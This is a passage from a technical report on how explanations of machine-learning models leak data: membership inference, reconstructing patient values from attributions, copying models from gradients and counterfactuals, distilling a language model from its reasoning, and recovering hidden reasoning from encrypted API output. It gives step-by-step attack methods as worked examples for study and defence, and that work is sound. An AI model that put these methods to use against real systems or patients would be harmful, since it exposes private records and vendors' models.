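An explanation can reveal personal data in two main ways. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs all or part of a private record, often that of the person whose case is being explained. Explanations that show real patients' records carry the clearest risk because they disclose the data directly. Attributions and counterfactuals revealed a lot in some experiments and nothing in others, and few of those experiments used hospital data.

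### What the explanation adds

Many models leak without any explanation. A neural network is often more confident about the records it learned from, so anyone who can see its confidence can make an informed guess about who was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage due to an explanation as a difference:

added leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Comparing how well an attacker does with and without explanations shows how much the explanations help. The attacker, their prior knowledge and query limit, the model's outputs and the measure of success all have to stay the same. If an attacker who sees only risk scores is correct for 60% of patients, and for 64% after also seeing explanations, the explanations add four percentage points to the attacker's accuracy.

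Few studies isolate how much explanations add to an attack. A new attack often combines explanations with a better statistical method or more queries, and its main reported result reflects their combined effect.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose an attacker has the records of 2,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The attack identifies ten of those members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Ten people have lost their privacy, even though the attack's overall accuracy is only about 50.3%. An attack that is right 60% of the time about everyone has a higher accuracy, but four in ten of the people it flags were never in the training data.

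A better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). For example, if an attack flags 3% of members and 0.1% of non-members, then among 1,000 of each it would flag 30 people correctly and one wrongly, so the attacker could be fairly sure that any person it flags is a member.

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, but members usually make up a smaller share of a real attacker's candidates. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, the same attack would wrongly flag 99 non-members for every 30 members it correctly flagged.

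### Five routes to an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways in which an attacker can obtain an explanation.

| Route | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|
| The service returns it | Someone with a login submits a record and reads the explanation |
| The attacker derives it | The service gives only scores, and the attacker runs LIME on them |
| It leaks from someone else's report | A patient shares a report, or a thief takes it from storage |
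| The attacker has privileged access | A contractor who is debugging the model sees how much each training record affects it |
| The owner releases a global artifact | A vendor publishes charts or a simplified model that explain the whole system |

Switching off a hospital's explanation feature only stops attackers from getting explanations through that feature. An attacker who sees the model's outputs can still generate explanations with LIME, although this may take thousands of queries. Switching off the feature also doesn't remove explanations that are already in emails or stolen files.

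An explanation of a whole model is hard to withdraw once released, and it can leak more than the model it describes. Allana and colleagues cite a study in which membership inference worked better against readable models and simplified copies than against opaque models. This finding counts against the readable models that Rudin recommends, but it comes from one study and may depend on how closely each model fitted its training data.

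Charts of a model's average output can reveal whether a person was in its training data. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, examine charts that show how this average changes with one input, such as age. Some of these charts include every value that input takes in the training data. An attacker who knows a person's age, blood pressure and other values can look for each one on the matching chart. If any value is missing, the person was not in the data. If all of them appear, the person may have been, and this is more likely if the values are unusual or precise.

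### The spread of the attribution scores

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, made the first extensive study of membership inference from explanations. Their simplest attack reduces the attribution scores φ₁ to φₙ for a record to a single number:

spread = Σ_i (φ_i − φ̄)²

Here φ̄ is the average score. The attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if the spread is below a threshold.

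The attack relies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a model switches from one answer to another. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records because it penalizes uncertain predictions on them. Far from the boundary, a small change in any input hardly affects the output, so all the gradients are close to zero, whereas some are large near the boundary. For example, a patient far from the boundary might have gradients of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, a spread of 0.02, while a patient near it might have gradients of 2, −1 and −1, a spread of 6. The attack would fail on the made-up sepsis score because its gradients are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 for every patient.

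Shokri and colleagues attacked neural networks they had trained on six datasets, two of them from hospitals. The attack clearly beat guessing on one hospital model, which used 6,170 yes-or-no inputs to predict which of 100 common procedures a patient in Texas had undergone. It did no better than chance on the other, which used 127 inputs to predict whether diabetes patients at 130 American hospitals would be readmitted within 30 days.

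The two networks differed in how much they had memorised. The Texas network correctly classified 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, a sign of overfitting, or learning the quirks of the training data instead of general patterns. The diabetes network's figures were 64% and 61%. The number of input features also seems to matter. On artificial data, the link between gradients and membership was almost absent with up to about 100 features and appeared with roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

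The same attack failed on photographs, and it failed when the explanations came from LIME. An attacker who combined explanations with the model's outputs did no better than one who used only the stronger of the two, so the gradients may have added nothing for someone who can already see the model's confidence in each answer. They matter more when a service returns only an answer and an explanation.

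### Distance to the counterfactual

A counterfactual measures more directly how far a record is from the decision boundary. If training has pushed the boundary away from the records in the training set, those records should need larger changes before the model gives a different answer.

The results again depend on the data. Oksuz and colleagues report that a 2023 attack by Pawelczyk and others had an AUC of 0.679 on credit data (0.5 is chance) and caught 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This was one of the attack's stronger results. Several tests on census and diabetes data stayed close to chance.

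In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) used shadow models, which imitate the target model, to infer whether a record was in the target's training data. Because the attacker trains the shadow models, they know which records were used and can study how a model behaves differently on those records than on others. On EEG data (recordings of brain signals), the attack was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them.

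This comparison comes close to measuring added leakage, and 19 points is a large difference. But precision, the share of flagged records that were members, rose only from 70% to 71%, so an attacker would have been about as unsure as before whether any one flagged record was a member. The data are also less medical than they sound, since each of the 14,980 records is a set of 14 readings that the model uses to predict whether an eye is open or closed.

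### One explanation per target

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, made this kind of attack work with far fewer requests. The attacker first requests explanations for a few dozen records whose membership in the training data is already known, and uses them to choose a threshold. After that, each new target takes a single request.

With LIME, the attacker uses the weights w of the simple model that LIME fits near the record:

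distance = |score − threshold| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

For the patient in the sepsis example, this distance is |4.10 − 3.5| / √(0.30² + 0.02² + 0.01²), or about 2.0. The attacker compares it with the threshold from the first stage. LIME seemed safe in 2021, when researchers looked only at the spread of its weights. The 2026 attack gets a signal from the same kind of explanation by calculating this distance instead, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of safety.

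The table compares the new attack with two that don't use explanations. The simpler one queries the model once per record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the model's answer is correct. The other, by Choquette-Choo and others, sends about 10,000 altered copies of each record to measure how much the record can change before the model's answer changes. All figures are accuracies, and random guessing would score 50%.

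| Data | One query, no explanation | One LIME explanation | One counterfactual | 10,000 queries, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 69.2% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 66.1% | 71.0% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Texas hospital stays | 65.2% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 80.3% |

The counterfactuals come from Growing Spheres, the most effective of the three methods that Hamdache and colleagues tested. On the hospital data, it added about 17 points to the simple attack, while LIME added nothing. But the attacker in the last column, who sends thousands of requests and sees no explanations, did almost as well as the counterfactual attack on the hospital data and better on the location data. For that attacker, the main benefit of a counterfactual is that it replaces thousands of requests with one, so the attack takes less effort and is harder to notice. These differences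 are rough because the last column comes from earlier work and the attacks did not all use the same target models.

On census data with only 14 inputs, the attack was right 49% to 51% of the time with each of the three counterfactual methods. The model predicted new records about as well as its training records, and the training records were no farther from the decision boundary than the new ones.

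Failure to find an explanation can also hint at whether a patient was in the training data. On the Texas data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of non-members but only 78.4% of members, probably because members were too far from the decision boundary for its search. If the system reported that it could not find a counterfactual for a patient, there would be about an 84% chance that the patient was a member, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

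Counterfactuals for photographs also leaked membership. On a dataset of ten kinds of object, the attack was right 72% of the time when the explanation method blurred parts of a picture until the model changed its answer, and 84% of the time when the method generated a slightly different picture. With the generated pictures, members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs, the reverse of the usual pattern. The picture generator had learned from some of the model's training images, so part of this leak may have come from the explanation method rather than the model.

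Hamdache and colleagues report accuracy and AUC, not results at a very low false-positive rate. The 82% accuracy on hospital records is worrying, but it doesn't show how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence.

### Removing the important features

The third signal is how a model's confidence falls as an attacker erases parts of a record. As in a deletion test of faithfulness, the attacker blanks out the pixels with the highest or lowest attributions step by step and records the model's confidence. The pattern differs between members and non-members because the model relies on details it learned from its training images.

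Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2024 attack of this kind by Liu and others. With seven attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, it reached AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.93 on small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members. If there were as many members as non-members, more than 95% of those it flagged would be members.

The explanations account for only part of this. Liu and others also divided each image into segments and erased them without using an attribution, and this attack already did much better than older ones. Adding the attribution improved it further.

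In their project DeepLeak, Ben Hmida and colleagues built a stronger attack and used it on 15 explanation methods, finding up to 74.9% more leakage than Liu's attack had. Earlier tests had therefore understated the risk, but the figure does not measure how much leakage explanations add, because both attacks use them. The new attack also worked from the explanation alone, without the model's answer or confidence. According to Oksuz and colleagues, properties such as how sensitive an explanation is to small changes predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

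*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) tested image models that were first trained on a very large general collection and then on a smaller one. Hospitals may well build scan-reading tools this way, because they often have too few scans to train a large network from scratch. The paper's two new attacks on attributions did significantly better than earlier ones, especially at low false-positive rates.

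Unusual records tend to leak more because a model has to memorise what it can't learn from similar cases. In 2024, Ma and others exploited this with an attack that looks for vulnerable records first and ignores the rest. The attack covers fewer records but gives more confident results, which suits an attacker who wants to expose someone but has no particular target. For a hospital, the average risk could be low even when the risk to patients with rare diseases is high.

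### Working back from an explanation to a laboratory value

Membership inference concerns people in the training data. Model inversion can also affect a patient who arrived yesterday. In the sepsis example, lactate's Shapley value was its weight times its distance from the average, or 0.30 × (4.0 − 1.5) = 0.75. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can reverse the calculation:

lactate = 1.5 + 0.75 / 0.30 = 4.0

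The same steps give a heart rate of 80 + 0.60 / 0.02 = 110 and an age of 60 + 0.10 / 0.01 = 70. A report that contains only three attributions is therefore enough to recover the patient's whole record.

An attacker can calculate the weights and averages from attributions, without stealing them. Suppose the attacker submits two invented patients, with lactates of 1.0 and 3.0, and gets back lactate attributions of −0.15 and 0.45. The attribution rose by 0.60 while lactate rose by 2.0, so the weight is 0.30. The attribution would be zero at a lactate of 1.5, so that is the average. The same two requests can also reveal the weights and averages for heart rate and age if the invented patients differ in those too.

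Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved an attacker can recover inputs exactly from exact Shapley values when the model is a linear regression. For other models, and for the approximate values that commercial services usually return, the attacker has to estimate the inputs. Luo and others did this with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They sent their own inputs to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then reconstructed other users' inputs from those users' explanation reports. The attack worked on four types of model and was generally most effective against neural networks.

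It recovered important features, the ones a doctor most wants to see, more reliably than minor ones. Rounding may be one reason. If a report rounds attributions to one decimal place, the error is at most 0.05. In the sepsis example, this leaves an uncertainty of 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17, for lactate, but 0.05 / 0.01, or five years, for age.

Inverting attributions to recover a patient's values is a threat only when the explanation doesn't already show those values. Many clinical screens display "lactate 4.0" next to its attribution, so there is nothing to reconstruct. The danger is greater when a hospital removes the values and believes the remaining scores are anonymous. It might then send a vendor a log of risk scores and attributions for debugging.

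### Reconstructing images and hidden traits

Heat maps allow a similar attack on pictures. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Zhao and others in which the attacker trains a network on other images to reconstruct the original picture from a model's output and heat map. A heat map helps because it preserves the layout of the image. Reconstructions were better with heat maps than with the output alone, and better still with separate maps for several possible answers. Zhao and others also improved reconstructions when the target model gave no explanations, by training a substitute model to generate explanations.

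Measures of image quality can overstate or understate the harm. A blurred reconstruction of a face may still be recognisable, while a reconstruction that scores well may match the original mostly in the background. For a chest X-ray, the test would be whether the reconstruction shows the patient's disease or identity. A map with only 14 × 14 cells contains little fine detail about either, so an attacker's network fills in the rest with details typical of its training images.

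In an attribute inference attack, the attacker works out a hidden trait, such as a person's race or sex. Oksuz and colleagues report that Duddu and Boutet did this from explanations on four datasets with four kinds of model, and got better results than from the models' outputs. The attack worked even after the researchers had removed race and sex from the data, because other inputs were related to them. A hospital that deletes a sensitive column from its training data can therefore still reveal that information through explanations.

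### When the explanation is another patient's record

Explanations that show similar past cases can display personal data directly, whereas the attacks described so far infer it from numbers. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that explains an output by listing the training records that influenced it most. The method finds these records by calculating how the output would change if the model had been trained without each one. A training record often strongly influences its own result, so an attacker can submit a person's record and check whether it appears in the explanation. If it does, the person was certainly in the training data.

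They tested this on 2,000 of the diabetes patients, using a simpler model than before:

| Patients | One record shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Children under ten | 61% | 100% | 100% |

These are the shares of patients whose own record appeared in the explanation of their result. The attack on gradients had failed on data from the same hospitals, so the form of the explanation can matter more than the sensitivity of the dataset. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the patients, about four in each experiment, so their figures are uncertain, but these figures fit the general pattern that unusual people are more exposed. Differences between ethnic groups were smaller and less consistent.

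An attacker can also collect records without knowing anyone's data beforehand. For example, they can submit a record, take the records shown in the explanation, and submit those in turn. The largest group an attacker could collect this way contained about 228 of the 2,000 diabetes patients' records. About 700 patients never appeared in the explanation of anyone else's result, so this method could not reach them. On a set of animal photographs, a more elaborate attack recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training records.

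Müssener and colleagues found similar problems in newer and more widely used tools. Programs that show the nearest past cases or typical examples return training records by design. DiCE, a program for generating counterfactuals, also returns them if its user restricts it to real cases to make the results realistic. In tests that included heart disease data, all seven explanation methods allowed membership inference, and four allowed an attacker to extract training records. The criteria were lenient, since an attack counted as successful if it beat guessing or extracted one record, but the loss of even one patient's record is serious.

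One of the four methods is a chart that can reveal patients' records even though it doesn't appear to contain any. It has a line for each patient in the training data, showing how that patient's score would change with one input. In the sepsis example, the new patient's line would reach a score of 4.10 at a lactate of 4.0 on one chart, at a heart rate of 110 on another and at an age of 70 on the third. An attacker who can tell which lines belong to the same patient looks for the one score that appears on all three, which is the patient's actual score, and then reads the patient's input values off the charts. The attack fails if the lines share more than one score.

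Removing names from the cases shown in an explanation gives limited protection. A doctor in a small town may recognise a 34-year-old patient from a rare disease and a date of admission. Unlike the other attacks, this requires no technical skill.

### From benchmark data to hospital models

Most of the strongest results come from small photographs of everyday objects. DeepLeak also used traffic-sign images, which are relevant to driving but contain no personal data. None of the new image experiments used medical scans, so the figures are a poor guide to how much an explanation of a chest X-ray would leak.

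For tables of patient data, the two hospital datasets that Shokri and colleagues used are a better guide, and they gave opposite results. A sepsis model is probably more like the diabetes network than the Texas one if it has a moderate number of inputs and performs about as well on new patients as on the patients it was trained on. More training data also usually means less memorising, and Mass General Brigham trained its copy of Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters, while the Texas network was trained on 10,000 records. A network trained on a few thousand scans or a model for a rare disease would be more likely to overfit.

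Membership inference also assumes that the attacker already has the person's record. An attacker with a patient's full hospital chart learns little from finding out that the patient was in a general sepsis dataset. The finding is much more harmful if everyone in the training data has the same condition, as in a model built at an HIV clinic. An insurer with an applicant's blood results could then learn the diagnosis from membership alone. Inversion and explanations that show real cases don't require the attacker to have the record, so they may be the larger risk for most hospitals.

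An outsider can also buy queries from a commercial AI service but normally can't log in to a hospital's record system. An attacker who does have access, such as a curious employee or someone with a stolen password, could often open the patient's chart directly. Explanations therefore create a new danger mainly when they reach people who don't have the records, such as vendors, researchers, insurers or the patients themselves.

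A hospital can test for some of this risk because it knows which records were used to train its model. It can run the same attack with and without explanations and compare the results at a low false-positive rate. Separate results for rare patients would show whether they face more risk than the average suggests. Many hospitals lack the staff to do this, so vendors could run the tests before selling a model.

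### Experiments, not known thefts

The attacks described here are researchers' experiments, and none is a known theft of patients' data through an explanation. Shokri and colleagues called their work a proof of concept in 2021 and said practical hurdles remained. By 2026, the one-request attack had removed one of these hurdles, the need for thousands of queries or for imitation models.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who sends one ordinary request per person looks like any other user, and a patient would probably never find out that someone had reconstructed their record from a leaked report. A hospital that records logins but not requests for explanations would have no evidence of whether an attack had happened.

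Statistics have caused a similar problem in medicine before. In 2008, Homer and others showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was in a published genetic dataset, even though it contained only totals for the whole group. The US National Institutes of Health ended open public access to such data before any victim was known. Shokri and colleagues note that Britain's data protection regulator has since listed this kind of attack, called membership inference, as a threat in its draft guidance on auditing AI.

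## How explanations help others copy or evade a model

Explanations can help an outsider build a working copy of a model (model extraction) or evade a detector. Gradients and counterfactuals greatly reduce the number of requests an attacker needs to copy some models, but rankings of important features did not help on average in a careful recent test. A language model's written reasoning can help train a rival model, and the leading American developers now withhold the full text of this reasoning even from paying customers.

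### What a vendor loses to a copy

A copy takes business from the vendor and can endanger the people in the training data. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues note in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that it may also help people game the model. Someone with a copy can query it as often as they like without the owner noticing. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on the original, and to run membership inference on many people with fewer queries to the original.

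Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original. This measure can make a poor copy look good. The payment-fraud system described earlier flags about 3,900 of 4.2 million transactions a day, so a copy that never flagged anything would agree with it 99.9% of the time. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copy of a decision tree can do well on typical cases and still lack whole branches.

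An attacker normally has to submit inputs and read the outputs to copy a model. A robotaxi passenger has almost no chance of copying the model, because they see only a few concept scores for scenes they did not choose.

### Copying the sepsis score

Suppose an attacker knows that the made-up sepsis score is a weighted sum of lactate, heart rate and age plus a constant, but doesn't know the three weights or the constant. If the service returns only scores, four invented patients are enough:

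| Lactate | Heart rate | Age | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | 60 | 2.65 | Starting point |
| 2.5 | 80 | 60 | 2.95 | Lactate's weight is 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 81 | 60 | 2.67 | Heart rate's weight is 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 61 | 2.66 | Age's weight is 0.01 |

The constant is then 2.65 − 0.45 − 1.60 − 0.60 = 0. If the service also returned a gradient explanation, the first query would reveal 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, and the score would give the constant. This saves only three queries, but the saving grows with the number of inputs. For a similar model that takes 784-pixel images, Milli and colleagues needed one query with a gradient instead of 784 without.

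Many services report only whether there is an alarm. A counterfactual reveals much more than that answer, because it marks a point on the decision boundary. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary of a model that computes a weighted sum, depending on how the program measures distance.

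If the program uses straight-line distance, the shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the size of each change is proportional to that input's weight. The new patient scores 4.10, and the threshold is 3.5. The nearest counterfactual lowers lactate by 1.989, heart rate by 0.133 and age by 0.066. These changes are in the ratio 30:2:1, the same as the weights, so the attacker can predict every alarm, though not the exact scores.

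The 2017 method for finding counterfactuals measures distance by adding up the changes to each input, and for this patient it changes only lactate, to 2.0. This reveals one point on the boundary but little about the other two weights. Otto and colleagues show that, for distances of this kind, the attacker needs at most one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or four for the sepsis score. Some programs return "robust" counterfactuals, which stay valid if the values change slightly. These double the number of queries, because the attacker also needs an ordinary answer for each one.

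The proofs assume that counterfactuals are exact and that inputs can take any value. A screen that rounds heart rate and age to whole numbers would hide the changes of 0.133 and 0.066, and the attacker would have to invent a patient much farther from the threshold.

Someone who can't choose the queries can still learn about the model from other people's results. If the model raises an alarm for two patients, it must also raise one for any patient whose values lie on a straight line between theirs. A counterfactual reveals more, because the model must give the same answer for every patient closer to the original record than the counterfactual is.

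### Gradients of larger networks

Milli and colleagues also proved that an attacker can use gradients to reconstruct a neural network with one hidden layer, under some conditions on its weights. Each hidden unit in such a network switches on at its own boundary. Between these boundaries, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its gradient is constant. Crossing a unit's boundary changes the gradient by that unit's contribution. The attacker finds two points with different gradients and repeatedly halves the distance between them until only one boundary lies between them, then does the same for every other unit.

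An attacker who sees gradients can work out the weights of a network with d inputs and h hidden units in on the order of h log h queries, compared with at least the order of d × h without gradients. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. Each ordinary answer gives the attacker one number to work with, while each gradient gives 784, so the attacker needs at least about 100 gradients or tens of thousands of ordinary answers.

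For deeper networks, they trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. The table gives their results for three models. Its last row gives the results for MEGEX, a later attack that doesn't require the attacker to have any images.

| Model attacked | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, weighted sum | 1 | 784 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
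| Small colour photographs, convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |
| Small colour photographs, attacker has no images | 2.5 million | 20 million |

The often-quoted result that an attacker needs 10 queries with gradients, rather than 1,000 without them, to make a copy with 95% accuracy comes from a 2018 test on an easy task. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. They helped very little when the attacker's copy of one of these networks, VGG11, had a different design. Averaging the gradients to produce a cleaner heat map made practically no difference to the attack. The lower of the query counts that Oksuz and colleagues report for MEGEX is still 2.5 million, which a service that limits requests could easily block.

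### Finding every split in a decision tree

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses counterfactuals to copy decision trees exactly. Suppose a hospital's tree raises an alarm when lactate is above 2 and heart rate is above 100. The attacker considers lactates from 0 to 10 and heart rates from 40 to 200, and submits the patient in the middle, with a lactate of 5 and a heart rate of 120. The tree raises the alarm. If each change is measured as a share of its range, the nearest counterfactual lowers the heart rate to 100, so the attacker learns that the tree splits there.

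The attacker then treats the two sides of 100 as separate regions and submits a patient from the middle of each. Below 100, the service finds no counterfactual, which means every patient there gets the same answer. Above 100, it returns a lactate of 2, which is the tree's other split. Two more queries confirm that there are no more splits. The attacker has recovered the tree in five queries and knows that the copy is complete.

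The same method works on random forests, which combine many trees, because a single large tree can represent any forest. In many of the experiments, the method needed far fewer queries than the earlier exact method for single trees. But the worst case grows quickly with the number of inputs. By the paper's formula, a tree with ten splits on each of two inputs could take 241 queries, and one with ten splits on each of five inputs could take 322,101. The main tests on forests used data on criminal defendants with only five inputs, so they give little evidence of how the method would perform on a sepsis model with dozens.

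The attack also needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. Magara and colleagues point out that real explanation services rarely offer this.

Attackers can still make approximate copies from ordinary counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Aïvodji and others that reached about 93% fidelity on census data with 1,000 queries. The attack worked better when the service returned several varied counterfactuals, but the 2017 paper recommends giving people several. Khouna and colleagues found that when the attacker simply trained a new model on the counterfactuals, approximate ones produced better copies than exact ones, probably because they were more varied. A vendor therefore can't assume that less exact counterfactuals are safer.

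### What the explanation adds to the attack

In November 2026, Magara and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from the effect of query choice in Autolycus, a copying attack that Oksuz and colleagues had developed. In this attack, the attacker starts with a few records, requests a LIME or SHAP explanation of each, changes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and submits the altered records. The attacker then trains a copy on the model's answers.

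Magara and colleagues kept the rest of the attack but picked the inputs at random. Across six datasets and five types of simple model, using SHAP's ranking instead of random choice changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (interval −1.77 to 1.35). LIME's ranking changed it by −0.64 points. The rankings raised fidelity by up to 9.8 points for some models and lowered it by up to 15.4 points for others, and the researchers found no rule for predicting which models would benefit.

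LIME also reports ranges, such as "heart rate between 95 and 110", and the ends of these ranges did help the attack, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But by default, LIME sets the ranges by dividing its background data into quarters, without using the model. In the 12 cases where the ranges clearly helped, attackers who calculated them from their own data did about as well. The service's ranges had a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attackers had no data on most of the possible answers.

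The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations. Its fidelity averaged 80.1%, compared with 76.3% for Autolycus with explanations, although it did slightly worse than Autolycus on data made up entirely of categories. On one model trained on crop data, hiding LIME's ranges cut Autolycus's fidelity from 80.4% to 39.5%, but the new attack, which doesn't use the ranges, reached 91.6%. A vendor who had tested this defence only against Autolycus would have greatly overestimated its protection.

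These results cover simple models of tabular data and assume that the attacker has some similar data and knows what type of model to copy. They also cover only attacks that use attributions to choose which inputs to change. The sizes of the attributions can reveal much more. For example, the Shapley values for two invented patients revealed the sepsis score's weights.

Attributions have also given mixed results for copying image models. Oksuz and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels were not informative enough for Autolycus to copy an image model. Another attack trained the copy to match the original's heat maps as well as its answers. This raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 1.53 on pictures of clothing, but by up to 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder sets of photographs. None of these sets contains medical scans.

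### Written reasoning as training data

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A language model's written reasoning is useful for this because it gives the new model steps to imitate as well as the answer. A plausible worked solution can teach a method even if it is unfaithful, meaning that the original model reached its answer in another way.

Developers were already withholding their models' raw reasoning in 2025. According to *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's documentation at the time, the Claude 4 models returned a summary of their reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the models the company runs for customers do not show their raw reasoning. The gpt-oss models do, but anyone can download their parameters, so OpenAI has much less to protect.

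In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

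Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses and account data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the episode to argue for limits on AI chip exports to China. The company accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.

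The figures don't show how much the reasoning added to what the rivals could learn from answers alone. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of Moonshot's were aimed at reasoning. MiniMax, by far the largest user, targeted coding and the use of software tools.

Anthropic has since tightened its restrictions. According to its late 2026 documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model summarizes the reasoning, and newer models leave out even the summary unless a developer asks for it. Customers still pay for all of the reasoning, and Claude may refuse to write it out in an answer.

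Customers do receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that they can send it back when they continue a conversation. In August, Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, drew attention to a paper that recovered hidden reasoning from the kind of encrypted text that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return. As a countermeasure, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's service now checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged before it accepts the encrypted reasoning. The check applies to all accounts for the two newest models, and only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four others.

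Legitimate developers may have to change programs that shorten or edit long conversations. Otherwise, the model will lose its earlier reasoning and may produce more text, which costs more. On four models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This also helps protect any patient details in the hidden reasoning if someone leaks a hospital's saved conversation.

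### What an auditor can no longer read

A hospital that wants to know why a language model suggested a diagnosis now has less information. In Young's tests, a misleading hint was mentioned far more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't compare a summary with the original. If the summary omits a sentence about a consultant's earlier opinion, the hospital's auditor may miss the most important clue.

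Developers keep their models' reasoning steps for their own checks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes analysing agents' reasoning steps as one layer of the company's safety measures. Outside auditors who receive only answers or summaries can't repeat that analysis.

The loss is limited, because even the full reasoning often omits what determined the answer. A hospital can still remove the consultant's note from the record, ask again several times, and see whether the diagnosis changes. This tests the note's influence directly and needs only the model's answers. It works less well when the auditor doesn't know what to remove, which is when the reasoning would have been most useful. A hospital that needs the full text can run a model with public parameters on its own computers, though it may be less capable than the best commercial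 models.

### Explaining a detector to the people who run it

Explanations can also help an intruder evade a security tool without copying it. Magara and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Quan and others, which found that attackers needed fewer queries to evade a model when they could see feature-importance explanations. Explanations can help an intruder make a copy to practise on, too. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments on security classifiers in which counterfactuals produced better copies than predictions alone.

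The same explanation can help both an honest customer and a criminal. If a bank explains a declined payment by saying that a smaller one would have gone through, a thief with a stolen card can use that information as easily as the card's owner can.

An explanation weakens a detector more if an intruder can change the revealed behaviour and still carry out the attack. In the network scan example, the number of machines contacted contributed heavily to the alarm. An intruder who contacts fewer machines learns less about the network or takes longer, so the detector still makes the attack harder. An explanation does much more damage to a detector that relies on an incidental detail, such as a file's name, because the intruder can change that detail and carry out the same attack.

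Defenders also benefit from explanations, because the people who maintain a detector need to find out that it relies on a file's name before an intruder does. Analysts need reasons too, but most of the evidence they ask for comes from the organisation's own records and reveals little about the detector.

Hiding explanations from analysts would make their daily work harder, but would protect the organisation only against intruders who could otherwise see the explanations, for instance through a stolen login or a leaked report. If the detector is a commercial product, an intruder may be able to buy it and study its explanations in private.

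## Technical ways to explain while leaking less

Engineers can reduce what an explanation leaks, but each technique protects only some of the assets at risk. Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that covers every route to an explanation. They recommend that anyone who calls a method private should state which asset it protects and which route it closes.

| Technique | What it protects | What it leaves open |
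|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | People in the training data | The person in the explanation, the model, any records the explanation method consults |
| Differentially private explanation method | People in the reference data | The person in the explanation, the model |
| Clipping, masking, noise, rankings | Membership or the explained record, depending on the design | New attacks, explanations that attackers compute themselves |
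| Grouped or synthetic cases | Past patients whose records would otherwise appear | Much of the decision boundary |
| Federated training | Raw records, which stay with their owners | Whatever the finished model and its explanations reveal |
| Encrypted computation, secure hardware | The record and the model during the calculation | The finished explanation |
| Proof of explanation | The model's parameters, while showing which model the vendor used | The finished explanation, and whether it is faithful |

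### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a computation releases. Take a computation M that includes some randomness, a set of records D, and a second set D′ that lacks one person's record but is otherwise the same. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

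and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Researchers call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

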